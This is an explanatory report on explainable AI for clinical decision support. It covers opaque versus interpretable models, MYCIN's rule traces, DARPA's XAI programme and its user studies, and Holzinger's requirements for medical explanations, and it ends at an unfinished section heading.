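# Explainable AI: its methods, its goals and the case for explanations in medical decision support

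## Opaque models, explanations and clinical decision support

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the attempt to build machine-learning systems that can give the people who depend on them understandable reasons for what the systems do. The label became prominent fairly recently. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme under it in 2017. Goebel, Chander and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable AI*, call the problem at least as old as early AI. Medical diagnosis was among the first applications of AI, and medicine has stayed central to XAI because a doctor who acts on a program's output remains responsible for what happens to the patient.

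Clinical decision support software gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a particular patient, which the clinician may accept or reject. In this report's running example, a doctor is deciding what to do for a patient with pneumonia. A program uses the patient's age, medical history, vital signs, blood tests and chest X-ray findings to estimate that the patient has a 30% risk of dying, and the doctor asks why.

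*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar real case. It used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 features for each, and 1,542 of the patients (10.86%) died. The predictions were meant to help hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. A predicted risk of 30% is nearly three times the average in these records and would support admission. But the number alone doesn't show the doctor whether it rests on age and blood pressure, which the doctor has probably already weighed, or on a mistyped laboratory value, in which case the doctor should disregard it.

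### Where the 30% comes from

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes the 46 features as input and returns a risk. During training, an algorithm goes through the records of past patients, compares the function's output with what happened to each patient, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 of their patients and kept the other 4,352 for testing. The algorithm derives the relation between blood pressure and death from the records, without anyone specifying it, and those records reflect the effects of whatever treatment the patients received.

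Researchers usually score such a model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the condition (here, one who died) above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC measures only ranking, so a model that predicted twice every patient's true risk could still score well.

Suppose training has produced a decision tree, which is a branching chain of yes-or-no questions. A patient is over 65, has a high level of urea in the blood and did not come from a nursing home. These answers lead to a group of 200 past patients with the same answers, 60 of whom died, so the model estimates a 30% risk of death. This is a complete account of how the model reached its estimate, and the doctor can follow the path and object to any step.

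Now suppose training has produced a deep neural network instead. Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017), in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*, describe the construction: units called neurons sit in a sequence of layers, and each neuron takes the outputs of the layer before it, forms a weighted sum, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. For a neuron in the first layer this amounts to

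h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₆x₄₆ + b)

where the x's are the patient's features, the w's are weights, b is a constant and f is the nonlinear function. A procedure called backpropagation adjusts the weights again and again to reduce the gap between the network's output and the right answer. Even a small network for this task, with two layers of 100 neurons between input and output, has 14,901 weights and constants.

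The hospital could print out all 14,901 parameters, and someone with a calculator could use them to reproduce the 30% exactly without learning the reason for it. No single weight captures the effect of age, because age enters all 100 neurons of the first layer, each of which combines it with the other 45 features, and the next layer combines the results again. Because f is not linear, the effect of ten more years of age also depends on the patient's blood pressure, urea and all the other features. Holzinger and colleagues make the general point that people can understand the mathematics of such models and still often find it impossible to see how and why a particular result arose.

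An opaque model, often called a black box, is one whose path from input to output a person cannot follow even with full access to it. This differs from secrecy, because publishing a simple scoring formula that a company had hidden lets people understand it, but publishing a neural network's weights does not make the network understandable. The glossary of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) ties the term to the people looking at the model, so a model could be a glass box to its developers and a black box to ward staff. Readability is also a matter of degree, since most readers could not follow a decision tree with several thousand branches, even though each branch is simple.

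### The vocabulary of explanation

A hospital can answer the doctor in two broad ways. It can use an interpretable model, which is simple or structured enough that a person can read how it reaches its output, such as the small tree above. Holzinger and colleagues call this ante-hoc explainability because the builders put it in before the model makes any predictions. Or the hospital can keep the network and add a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the opaque model's output produced by a separate procedure after training.

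A post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. For example, the procedure might list age and low blood pressure as the grounds for the 30% when the network's output in fact depended on the patient's having come from a nursing home. The doctor would get a reason that was sensible and readable but false. Fidelity (or faithfulness) is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) divides it into soundness and completeness. An explanation is sound if what it contains is true of the model, and complete if it contains enough to work out the output from the input. An interpretable model has fidelity by design, because the doctor reads the same model that produced the number.

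The doctor asked about one patient, so the answer is a local explanation. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, for instance how its risk estimates rise with age across all patients. The whole tree is a global explanation, and a single path through it is a local one. Post hoc methods are generally designed to give one or the other, and Markus and colleagues note that a global explanation is less accurate than a local one when applied to an individual prediction.

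Explanations also come in different forms. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the prediction. For example, starting from the average of 11%, age might add 9 points, urea 6 and low blood pressure 4. For an image such as the patient's chest X-ray, researchers can draw the attribution as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map. A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ for the model to give another output. For example, with normal urea, the estimate would have been 24%. This describes only the model's behaviour and does not show that lowering the patient's urea would make death less likely.

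Holzinger later used the term causability for how well an explanation gives a particular user causal understanding in a particular context of use. Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, while over-reliance means following wrong advice. A doctor who sends home a dangerously ill patient because the screen showed 3% has over-relied on the model, even if the accompanying explanation looked good.

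Some authors treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, and those who distinguish them do so in incompatible ways. *Explain To Decide* (2023) associates interpretability with the question "why?" and explainability with "how?". A table of definitions in *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) includes one that reverses this, with interpretability covering how the model works. Practitioners also disagree, and in interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants considered the terms interchangeable. The meaning of "explainable AI" varies too. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* restricts it to post hoc methods, while Markus and colleagues also count a system as explainable if its model is inherently readable.

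From here on, the terminology follows Markus and colleagues. "Explainable AI" covers both routes, "interpretable" describes models that a person can read directly, and "explanation" on its own can refer to either kind of account.

### Programs that printed their rules

This problem took a different form in early medical programs. MYCIN, which Shortliffe and Buchanan described in 1975, advised on infections using if-then rules that its builders collected from medical experts. One rule was roughly that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8 on the program's certainty scale, that it is *Neisseria*.

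Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, show how MYCIN turned such rules into explanations. The builders wrote every rule from a set of 60 basic components, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a sentence. It also recorded the goals it had pursued and the rules it had tried. When MYCIN displayed a question, such as whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The program then printed the rule it was working on, separating the conditions already established from those still open. A second WHY moved one step up the chain, to the higher goal that the current one served. HOW moved down the chain and printed the grounds for an earlier conclusion. If those grounds were an answer the doctor had typed in, the program printed "You said so" with the number of the question.

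MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter from the MYCIN team, Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in program code, and the group then noticed that an English version would partly justify the program's question to a physician. When the team surveyed 200 physicians almost ten years later, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

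These traces had excellent fidelity, since the rule on the screen was the rule the program had applied, but they still disappointed people. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found out why when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the program did not contain this reason, so a student who asked why would only see the rule again. The traces also did not explain the order of the program's questions. A doctor might suppose that MYCIN considered bacterial before viral meningitis for some clinical reason, when often the order reflected only the sequence in which people had entered the rules.

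Clancey later recalled labelling his own printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade passed before he decided that it really represented what certain doctors knew. When asked to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors very often could not supply the missing reasons either. The team's retrospective also describes failures in conversation. The program interpreted each question without reference to earlier exchanges, and a simple question could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew.

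The other weakness was brittleness, which had little to do with explanation. The computer scientist John McCarthy, quoted in *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), said that brittle programs are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually give no sign of having reached their limits. In the 1996 web edition of *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy gives an example from MYCIN. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. A physician would know to treat the diarrhoea. Someone had to foresee each such gap and write a rule for it by hand, and the programs could not learn from cases.

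### Performance without a trace

Statistical learning removed the need to write the rules. Given enough records, an algorithm could fit patterns that no expert had put into words, but there was no longer a list of rules to print. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the successful newer methods as building models that use their own internal representations, and says these models perform well but are opaque.

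The pneumonia research took place midway through this change. In the mid-1990s project that Caruana and colleagues look back on, neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that multiplies each of the patient's features by a weight and adds the results. On another set the gap was only about 0.02. The researchers also tested a program that learned readable rules from the data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

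Asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. Using this pattern to guide admission would have been dangerous, because it would have marked patients who needed admission as safe. The researchers inferred that the neural networks, trained on similar records, had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix that fault, such as retraining without the asthmatics, but they could not look for others. For example, the networks might have scored pregnancy as protective if pregnant women also got aggressive care. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single visible weight that anyone could change.

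Nobody showed that the networks contained a second dangerous pattern. The objection was that nobody could check, and it cost the project its most accurate models. (Whether readability has to cost accuracy is a separate question, and a disputed one.)

### Who is asking

The question "Why 30%?" means different things depending on who asks it. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) traces the field's unsettled vocabulary to such differences, since several communities use the same words for needs that are compatible but not identical. In the pneumonia case, at least four people might ask the question.

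- The developer wants to know whether the model has picked up something like the asthma pattern. That calls for a global view, and the developer can put up with technical detail.
- The clinician wants to know whether the figure holds for this patient. Markus and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians asked to see the features behind a prediction, so as to check that they were appropriate ones. Clinicians also have to justify decisions to colleagues.
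- The patient wants to know what the number means for the treatment on offer, in words that presuppose no statistics and little medicine.
- The regulator asks about the model across everyone it will affect, for instance whether it is less accurate for some groups. Gunning, Stefik and colleagues (2019), in *XAI*, mention policy-makers who need to assess fairness.

An explanation that suits one audience may be useless to another. A feature attribution can help a clinician spot a mistyped urea value, but it does not give a regulator error rates by age group, and a patient may find it unreadable. *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?* argues that existing methods seldom specify their intended users and so make most sense to the engineers who build them. MYCIN's debugging command also made most sense to the system's developers at first.

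The reasons for wanting explanations can conflict. The MYCIN team wanted them for debugging, but also for persuasion, because physicians are morally and legally responsible for the outcome and so must understand a recommendation and sometimes be persuaded to accept it. But an explanation that persuades doctors will also do so when the system's output is wrong, unless it helps them notice the error. DARPA's programme focused on end users, who have to act on the output and therefore need to know when to trust it.

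## Gunning and the DARPA research programme on explainable AI

David Gunning, a programme manager at DARPA with more than 30 years of experience in AI, set up the XAI programme. One of his earlier DARPA projects had produced Siri, and he had been a vice president of Cycorp, the company that grew out of the CYC project. The fullest description of the XAI programme's design is his 2019 article with David Aha, who led the evaluation team. They wrote it as insiders, before most of the results were available.

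Gunning and Aha start from a user who has a task to do and receives an output such as "this is a cat", with a probability of 0.93. The user has two questions about this output, "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" Three more are about the system's behaviour over many cases, namely when it succeeds, when it fails and "When can I trust you?" The last is how to correct an error. A doctor looking at a 30% risk of death could ask all six questions.

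DARPA's definition of explainable AI is similarly broad. A system qualifies if it can explain its rationale to a human user, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave. So a list of the reasons for one patient's 30% would not be enough if the doctor still didn't know which patients the model tends to be wrong about. According to Gunning and Aha, the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that people would understand through effective explanations, and because the team was interested in the psychology of explanation.

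Gunning and Aha give two examples of the end users the programme was meant to serve. One is an intelligence analyst who needs to know why a program flagged some activity for investigation. The other is an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route and has to decide how to use it on later missions. Neither built the system or can be expected to read its code.

### Three strategies

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA's page on the programme, describes a plan to create a portfolio of methods from which future developers could choose, depending on how much performance and explainability they needed. The plan assumed that the most accurate models are often the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this assumption with a graph that they call notional, and a later section examines whether the assumption is right.

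They sort the techniques into three strategies, which differ in what they change about the learning process.

Deep explanation keeps the neural network but modifies it or the way it learns. A developer can select different training data, rearrange the layers, or change the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), in the hope that the network will form internal features that people can recognise. The team at Raytheon BBN, for example, worked with networks in which researchers had matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. If those neurons are active, the system can report that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars.

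Deep explanation also includes training a second network to generate the explanation, much as other networks generate captions for photographs. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides from the programme's first year, gives the example of a sentence that identifies a downy woodpecker by its black and white colouring and the red mark on its head. The second network can produce such a sentence without anyone identifying the features that the first network uses. This is convenient, but it does not guarantee that the sentence reflects how the first network classified the image. The sentence may cite the bird's markings when the first network relied on the tree in the background.

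The interpretable-models strategy replaces the network with a model whose structure people can read. Gunning and Aha cite the Bayesian rule list as an early example, which came from research on predicting strokes. The team at the University of Texas at Dallas worked on a family of probabilistic models that includes decision trees, and its interface was meant to let users debug the model themselves.

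Model induction explains a trained model without changing it. A separate procedure varies the model's inputs, records how the outputs change, and infers a simpler model that behaves in approximately the same way. Gunning and Aha's example is LIME, which a later section explains. The CAMEL system, from the company Charles River Analytics, identifies concepts in the trained model that users would recognise, includes or removes them one after another, and builds a causal model of their effect on the output. In the company's example from a strategy game, a user asks why the program attacked, and CAMEL gives a counterfactual explanation: the program would have retreated if a particular enemy's health had been 50% higher.

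The second strategy is ante-hoc and model induction is post hoc. Deep explanation includes both kinds, since a network trained to form recognisable features has part of its explanation built in, while a second network used to explain the first is post hoc.

### Teams and test problems

DARPA formulated the programme in 2015, according to XAITK, the website for its software toolkit. It published the call for proposals in 2016, and work began in May 2017. The first phase, meant to demonstrate the technology, lasted 18 months. The second was to last 30 months and include a series of formal evaluations.

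Eleven teams from universities and companies developed the systems. Each had to supply an explainable model and an explanation interface, the part that the user sees. Another team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. Its first task was to summarise what psychologists and philosophers already knew. *DARPA XAI Literature Review* (2019), which has a bibliography of about 60 pages, came out of that work. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the systems. Gunning and Aha call it independent, though it belongs to the same government department as DARPA.

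The teams tested their systems on two kinds of problem that mattered to the Department of Defense. In data analytics, a program classifies items in large collections of images, video and text, and an analyst decides which to report or pursue. These programs often produce false alarms. In autonomy, a program makes a series of decisions to control a drone or similar system, and an operator decides which future tasks to give it. Five teams worked only on analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both.

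None of the main test problems was medical. Gunning's 2017 list of fields that need explainable AI included medicine, alongside finance, law and transport, and the data used at Texas A&M included posts from online health forums, but no team set out to predict what would happen to patients. The analyst's position resembles a doctor's, because both receive recommendations of uneven quality about individual cases and are responsible for how they act on them. The operator's position is less similar, because in the autonomy problems the explanation came in a review after the mission, whereas a doctor needs it before deciding whether to admit the patient.

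### Measuring an explanation

Gunning and Aha decided against measuring a model's explainability automatically, although they remark that this would be convenient. They reasoned that an explanation's effectiveness depends on what it does for the person who receives it, which only experiments with people can reveal. The IHMC team therefore drew up a model of the explanation process that specifies what to measure at each step. The pneumonia case can illustrate this process.

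1. The doctor receives the 30% together with an explanation. Researchers can check the explanation against criteria for a good one, which they have fixed in advance, and can ask the doctor how clear, complete and useful it seems. The rating measures satisfaction.
2. The explanation changes the doctor's mental model, meaning the doctor's own idea of how the program works. Researchers test this by asking the doctor to describe the program or to predict its output for a new patient.
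3. With a better mental model the doctor may make better decisions. This is task performance, and here the measure would be how often the doctor admits the patients who need a hospital bed and sends home those who don't.
4. The doctor's first reaction may be unwarranted trust or unwarranted suspicion. As the mental model improves, this is supposed to give way to appropriate trust, and with it to appropriate reliance.

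Each step is a hypothesis, and the process can fail at any of them. A doctor may like an explanation but misunderstand the program, or understand the program well but make no better decisions. Gunning and Aha write that the recommendation and the mental model together may improve the user's performance or reduce it. The IHMC researchers also thought that, to develop appropriate trust, users would have to go beyond reading explanations and explore how the system behaves, especially in borderline cases, and learn how others can fool it.

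The evaluation plan has four experimental conditions. In the first, people do the task with the XAI system but see no explanations. In the second, they see an explanation for every output. In the third, they see partial explanations, so that researchers can find out what the missing element contributes. In the fourth, a control group uses a state-of-the-art system that cannot produce explanations.

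The control group is needed because making a system explainable may reduce its accuracy. Suppose that doctors make the right admission decision for 80% of patients when the XAI system gives no explanations and for 84% when it does, but for 85% with the best opaque model. The explanations have helped, but the hospital would still do slightly better with the opaque model. A study that compared only the first two groups would miss this. The plan also required each team to report its model's accuracy alongside that of non-explainable systems.

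Teams could choose their own test problems for the first round, in autumn 2018. That made it easier to start, but results from answering questions about photographs and from a driving simulator cannot be compared on a common scale. Gunning and Aha's article describes encouraging early findings but gives no figures for them. Explanations from the SRI International team reportedly improved users' performance substantially, and examples chosen by the Rutgers team reportedly helped people judge when to trust an image classifier.

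### The 2019 article in *Science Robotics*

In December 2019 Gunning, who had by then moved to Facebook, published a short overview of the field with Mark Stefik, Jaesik Choi, Timothy Miller, Simone Stumpf and Guang-Zhong Yang. Stefik led the programme's team at the Palo Alto Research Center. The article is more cautious than the programme's own documents. Gunning and his co-authors acknowledge that some applications may not need explanations, and that some AI researchers consider the emphasis on them misplaced, too difficult and perhaps unnecessary. But they hold that explanations are essential for critical applications, including medicine.

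Gunning and colleagues distinguish full from partial explanations. A fully interpretable model gives a full explanation because everything it does can be seen. A partial explanation reveals important pieces of the model's reasoning. Their examples of partial explanations are measures of how much each variable matters, simple models that approximate a complicated one near a single point, and saliency maps. These include most of the explanations a hospital could add to an opaque model after training.

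On their account, a model is interpretable when it obeys constraints from its field of application. One such constraint is monotonicity, which means that the output may move in only one direction as a certain input rises. A hospital could require that the predicted risk of death never fall as urea rises. If Caruana's colleagues in the 1990s had required that asthma never lower the predicted risk, the networks could not have learned the asthma pattern, but someone would have had to think of asthma first.

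Interpretability therefore can't be defined once for all fields, because a constraint that makes sense to a lung specialist may mean nothing to a loan officer. Gunning and colleagues add that every explanation depends on the task and on the user's abilities and expectations, so the same model could be intelligible in one hospital department and not in another. This makes it hard to certify a model as "explainable" without naming its intended users.

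They also admit that there was no common way to measure whether an XAI system is more intelligible to a user than a system without explanations. Researchers could ask users for ratings or record whether the users' decisions improved, but how to measure this reliably and consistently was still an open research question. By then the programme was two and a half years old and had completed its first round of evaluations.

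The article closes with four open issues. The first is whether to start from the computer or from people, that is, whether a system should adapt its explanations to what a particular user doesn't know and learn from that user's feedback. The second is how to balance accuracy and interpretability, while also considering fidelity and the amount of computation required. The third is abstraction. People describe a big plan in big steps, and researchers have long struggled to make programs find such high-level descriptions on their own. The fourth is the difference between explaining a decision and explaining a system's competence, for instance whether there are kinds of solution it can never find. This last issue is close to the question "When do you fail?" from the programme's first slides, and for a doctor, knowing the system's limits may matter more than knowing the reasons behind any one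 prediction.

### What the programme reported by 2021

Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides from July 2021, that 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. About 10,800 of them, or 85%, did an experiment without supervision, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call.

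Turek draws several lessons from these studies. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was difficult enough for the help to matter. They were more helpful when the system was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could also make users perform worse. The measures could change over time.

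The lesson that users like explanations concerns the first step of the evaluation model, and people can like an explanation that misleads them. The claim that explanations help most when the system is wrong would matter much more for medicine if it holds, because it suggests a remedy for over-reliance. But Turek gives no effect sizes for it, and the one report cited on the slide covers only the first phase. Researchers have since tested directly whether it holds for clinicians, and a later section covers those experiments.

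Turek also lists results from particular teams, including the Berkeley team's guided zoom. This technique compares the parts of an image that a classifier relied on with the evidence it had used for that class in training. If they don't match, the technique can correct the prediction. Although it was built for explanation, it made a neural network somewhat more accurate, at least at telling very similar things apart. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

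Berkeley researchers also let users give a self-driving car advice in the form of written rules. This increased trust significantly more than explanations alone did. Turek also reports an improvement in safety, which matters because greater trust is only desirable if the car is trustworthy.

One result came from medicine, where the Rutgers team worked with GE Healthcare on a classifier that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in medical images. Their method, Bayesian teaching, treats explanation as a teaching problem. It selects the few training images that would best lead a learner to the classifier's conclusion, and it shows a radiologist examples with and without the condition. According to Turek, the radiologists in the study could predict the classifier's answer better than they could predict the condition itself, so they had acquired a good mental model of the classifier. But the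 finding does not establish that they diagnosed any better, and a radiologist who can predict the classifier's answer still has to work out whether it is correct.

### Oregon State's experiments

The most detailed evidence from a single team comes from Oregon State University, where researchers studied people trying to understand a program that plays strategy games. The program learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards that follow. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared the effects of two kinds of explanation on 124 students, none of whom had studied computer science or taken a course in AI.

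The researchers built a simple game for the purpose. The program controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and at each of 14 decision points it must attack something in one of them. Damaging or destroying enemies earns points, and harm to its own side costs points. For every possible action a in a situation s, the program estimates the total future reward, Q(s,a), and it picks the action with the highest total. The total alone tells an observer very little, so the researchers trained six separate networks, one for each type of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. The total is then a plain sum:

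Q(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) + Q₂(s,a) + … + Q₆(s,a)

The first type of explanation shows these six numbers as bars for each action. A student can see, for example, that the program rejected an attack because of a large expected penalty for harming friends. The bars have high fidelity because they show the same numbers that the program adds up to choose an action.

The second type was a saliency map. To make one, the researchers altered an object in the game, for example by turning it from a friend into an enemy or changing its health by 30%, and recorded how much the network's output changed. The larger the change, the brighter they coloured the object.

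One group of students saw the bars, one saw the maps, one saw both and one saw neither. At each decision point, the students predicted what the program would attack before seeing its action and any explanation. At the end of the two-hour session, they described in writing how the program worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct concepts.

Only the group that saw both bars and maps scored significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, students who had seen bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012). The difference for maps was weaker and could more easily have been chance (p = 0.086).

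The two explanations also helped people notice different things. The program had a fault that the researchers called paranoia: it predicted heavy penalties for harming friendly units even for many actions that attacked enemies. All eight students who spotted this had seen the bars. Fifteen students noticed that the program behaved differently when it was close to destruction, and 10 of them had seen the maps.

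The prediction results were less encouraging. In all four groups, success varied greatly between decision points and did not improve during the session. Students could learn to describe the program better and still be unable to predict reliably what it would do, which users need to do to know when to step in.

*From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's next program, built for a game based on StarCraft 2. The team suspected that people had struggled to form a coherent picture of the earlier program because it did not represent its own situation coherently. The new program learns to predict how the game will develop and searches through possible future moves before it acts. Its search tree is a complete record of how it arrived at a move. In a study with 22 people, the 11 who could browse the tree made 48 remarks about the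 program's reasoning that drew on the explanation, while the 11 who saw a program that did not look ahead made 20. The comparison is loose, because a tree several moves deep gives people more to remark on.

The researchers also noticed that participants had to invent their own procedure for working through the explanations. They therefore adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises. In the version for AI, a facilitator first explains the domain and the program's goal. For each decision under review, the participant then considers what should happen, what did happen and why, and writes down what to learn from it. The review ends with a summary of the lessons. Participants have to commit to an expectation before they see the program's move, which makes it harder to accept the move passively.

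Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested this procedure on people who knew such games but had no background in AI. Participants tried to find ten real flaws in the program's reasoning. All of them had the same full explanation of that reasoning, and half also followed the review procedure. Dodge and colleagues report that people who followed the procedure submitted an average of 13.2 problem reports, against 6.3 from the others. A larger share of their reports also described real flaws, which suggests that the extra questions did more than prompt them to complain. On average, they were almost six times as likely to find any particular flaw.

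Since both groups had the same explanations, the procedure made the difference. Dodge and colleagues concluded that understanding an AI system is a form of learning, and that researchers should design explanations as teachers design lessons, with a goal and an activity for the learner. They did not test which part of the procedure was responsible. Both groups received explanations, so the experiment does not show how much the explanations contributed. Because the review takes time, a hospital could use something like it to examine a risk model before introducing it, or to go over a month's cases, but hardly for each patient in an emergency department.

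### Which aims the programme met

Gunning's slides of November 2017 listed the programme's milestones, and the programme met the ones that called for building things. By the first evaluations, all eleven teams had approaches under development and test problems to try them on. The IHMC team published its review of psychological theories, and XAITK now presents the programme's software.

The plan to compare the systems was less successful. In 2017 the second phase was called "Comparative Evaluations", and all the teams were to work on common problems. By 2019 Gunning and Aha were describing evaluations on problems that the developers and the evaluator would select. Turek's summary contains no ranking of the eleven systems or the three strategies, so a hospital cannot learn from it whether to buy an interpretable model or add explanations to an opaque one.

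The psychology team's target also changed. In 2017 the team was to deliver a computational model of explanation as working software, which could in principle have predicted how well an explanation would serve a user. The schedule in Gunning and Aha's article lists a theoretical model instead. Researchers can use the diagram of satisfaction, mental models, performance and trust to decide what to measure, but they still have to run an experiment for each new system.

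The central aim was for end users to understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively, without a loss of performance. Guided zoom is a favourable example on performance, but it is only one technique, tested on three sets of photographs, and does not show that the others avoid a loss. The Oregon State experiments found gains in understanding, which depended on the combination of explanations and on what people did with them. The evidence is thinnest on appropriate trust. Much of what Turek reports is that users preferred explanations or trusted a system more, which does not show that they trusted it when they should have.

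## What Holzinger and colleagues ask of explainable systems in medicine

DARPA's teams worked mainly on defence problems. In December 2017, seven months after those teams started, Andreas Holzinger of the Medical University of Graz and three colleagues set out what explainable AI would need for medicine. His co-authors were Chris Biemann, who works on language technology, Constantinos Pattichis, who works on the analysis of medical images, and Douglas Kell, who studies how the shape of blood clots can be used to learn about disease. Their paper is a research plan, and its proposals are based more on the four authors' skills than on any survey of doctors. Holzinger then wrote two papers with other colleagues about how to tell whether a doctor has understood an explanation.

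### Three kinds of data and one requirement

Holzinger and colleagues call medicine a very special domain because doctors work with complex data of different kinds, held in different places. They concentrate on images, text and "omics" data, which are large-scale measurements of molecules such as genes (genomics) or proteins (proteomics). All three may contribute to a single result. For the pneumonia patient, the chest X-ray is an image and the medical history is text, and a future model might add measurements of proteins in the patient's blood. If the 30% came from all three, a heat map over the X-ray would explain only part of it, and the doctor could not tell from the map whether the X-ray had mattered more than the history.

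Holzinger and colleagues' central requirement is that when a system assists medical professionals, or in some cases overrules them, they must have a chance, on demand, to understand the machine's decision and retrace how it came about. They don't call for a ban on automatic learning or a duty to explain everything all the time. A doctor who agrees with the 30% can ignore the explanation, but the hospital must be able to produce one if the doctor disagrees, if a student wants to learn from the case or if the case ends up in court.

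In their conclusion, Holzinger and colleagues also ask that people be able to influence the decision process interactively. A printed explanation might meet their first demand but not this one, which requires a system that accepts corrections.

Holzinger and colleagues are less clear about what retracing a decision involves. They note that "understanding" in explainable AI usually means functional understanding, or knowing how a model behaves without knowing its inner workings. They also count post hoc methods such as LIME as a way to make a decision reproducible on demand. On that reading, a doctor could retrace the 30% using an approximation, without seeing the computation that produced the figure. Whether that is enough depends on how faithful the approximation is to the model, and the requirement sets no minimum.

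Holzinger and colleagues called for explainable systems partly because they expected the European Union's data protection regulation, then five months from taking effect, to make opaque models difficult to use in business. Ankolekar (2026) writes in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that this regulation and the EU's AI Act give patients legal grounds to seek explanations, but that neither specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice.

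Holzinger and colleagues also concede that human experts are sometimes unable or unwilling to explain their decisions, although people often assume they can. Clancey had found the same when he asked doctors to justify the rules behind MYCIN. Others could use this concession to argue that machines should get the same latitude, but Holzinger and colleagues do not draw that conclusion.

### Images as sums of waves

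For images, Holzinger and colleagues want to replace much of a neural network with components that people can look at. Their example of an opaque image model is a ResNet, a deep network that can have 152 layers. Its lower layers represent the image by passing many small filters over it, and the number of layers makes it very difficult to understand what happens inside.

The replacement is AM-FM decomposition. The name stands for amplitude modulation and frequency modulation, as in radio. It treats the image as a sum of wave patterns:

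s(x₁, x₂) = A₁(x₁, x₂) cos φ₁(x₁, x₂) + … + A_L(x₁, x₂) cos φ_L(x₁, x₂)

Here s is the brightness at the point (x₁, x₂), and each of the L terms is a pattern of light and dark stripes. The amplitude A gives the strength of the stripes. The phase φ gives the position within the light-dark cycle, and the rate at which φ changes across the image gives the stripes' spacing and direction. Since the strength, spacing and direction can vary from place to place, a few terms can represent an irregular texture.

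Holzinger and colleagues demonstrate this on ultrasound images of two plaques, which are deposits in the wall of the carotid artery in the neck. The plaque that had caused symptoms had large dark regions very close to its surface, corresponding to fats or other dangerous components. The original image showed no structure over these regions, but the frequency components revealed a rich structure with sharp changes. The frequency components of the other plaque, which had caused no symptoms, were more regular.

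The second demonstration uses four electron-microscope images of clotted blood. Two came from healthy people and show fibres like spaghetti. A third shows the dense, matted deposits found in type 2 diabetes, and the fourth shows diabetic blood after an added protein had removed the deposits. For each image, the procedure selected dominant filters that together reconstructed the original with a structural similarity score above 0.85. Ten to thirty filters were enough to describe these varied images. Holzinger and colleagues contrast this with the 152 layers of a ResNet, which are hard to visualise.

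The contrast is a bit unfair, because the filters only describe an image while the layers also classify it. The authors had not yet built a classifier from these components. They planned a network that would take maps of amplitude and frequency as inputs, and a hybrid in which the decomposition would replace most of a ResNet's lower layers. The hybrid's upper layers would still be a neural network and might be opaque. A doctor who could see every wave in an X-ray would also need to know how a particular wave relates to pneumonia. Researchers had already used such components in screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, which gave some reason to expect that this could be worked out.

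They also describe activation maximization, which constructs the input that most strongly activates a network's output for a given class. A later section covers this method.

### Linked sources for omics, knowledge bases for text

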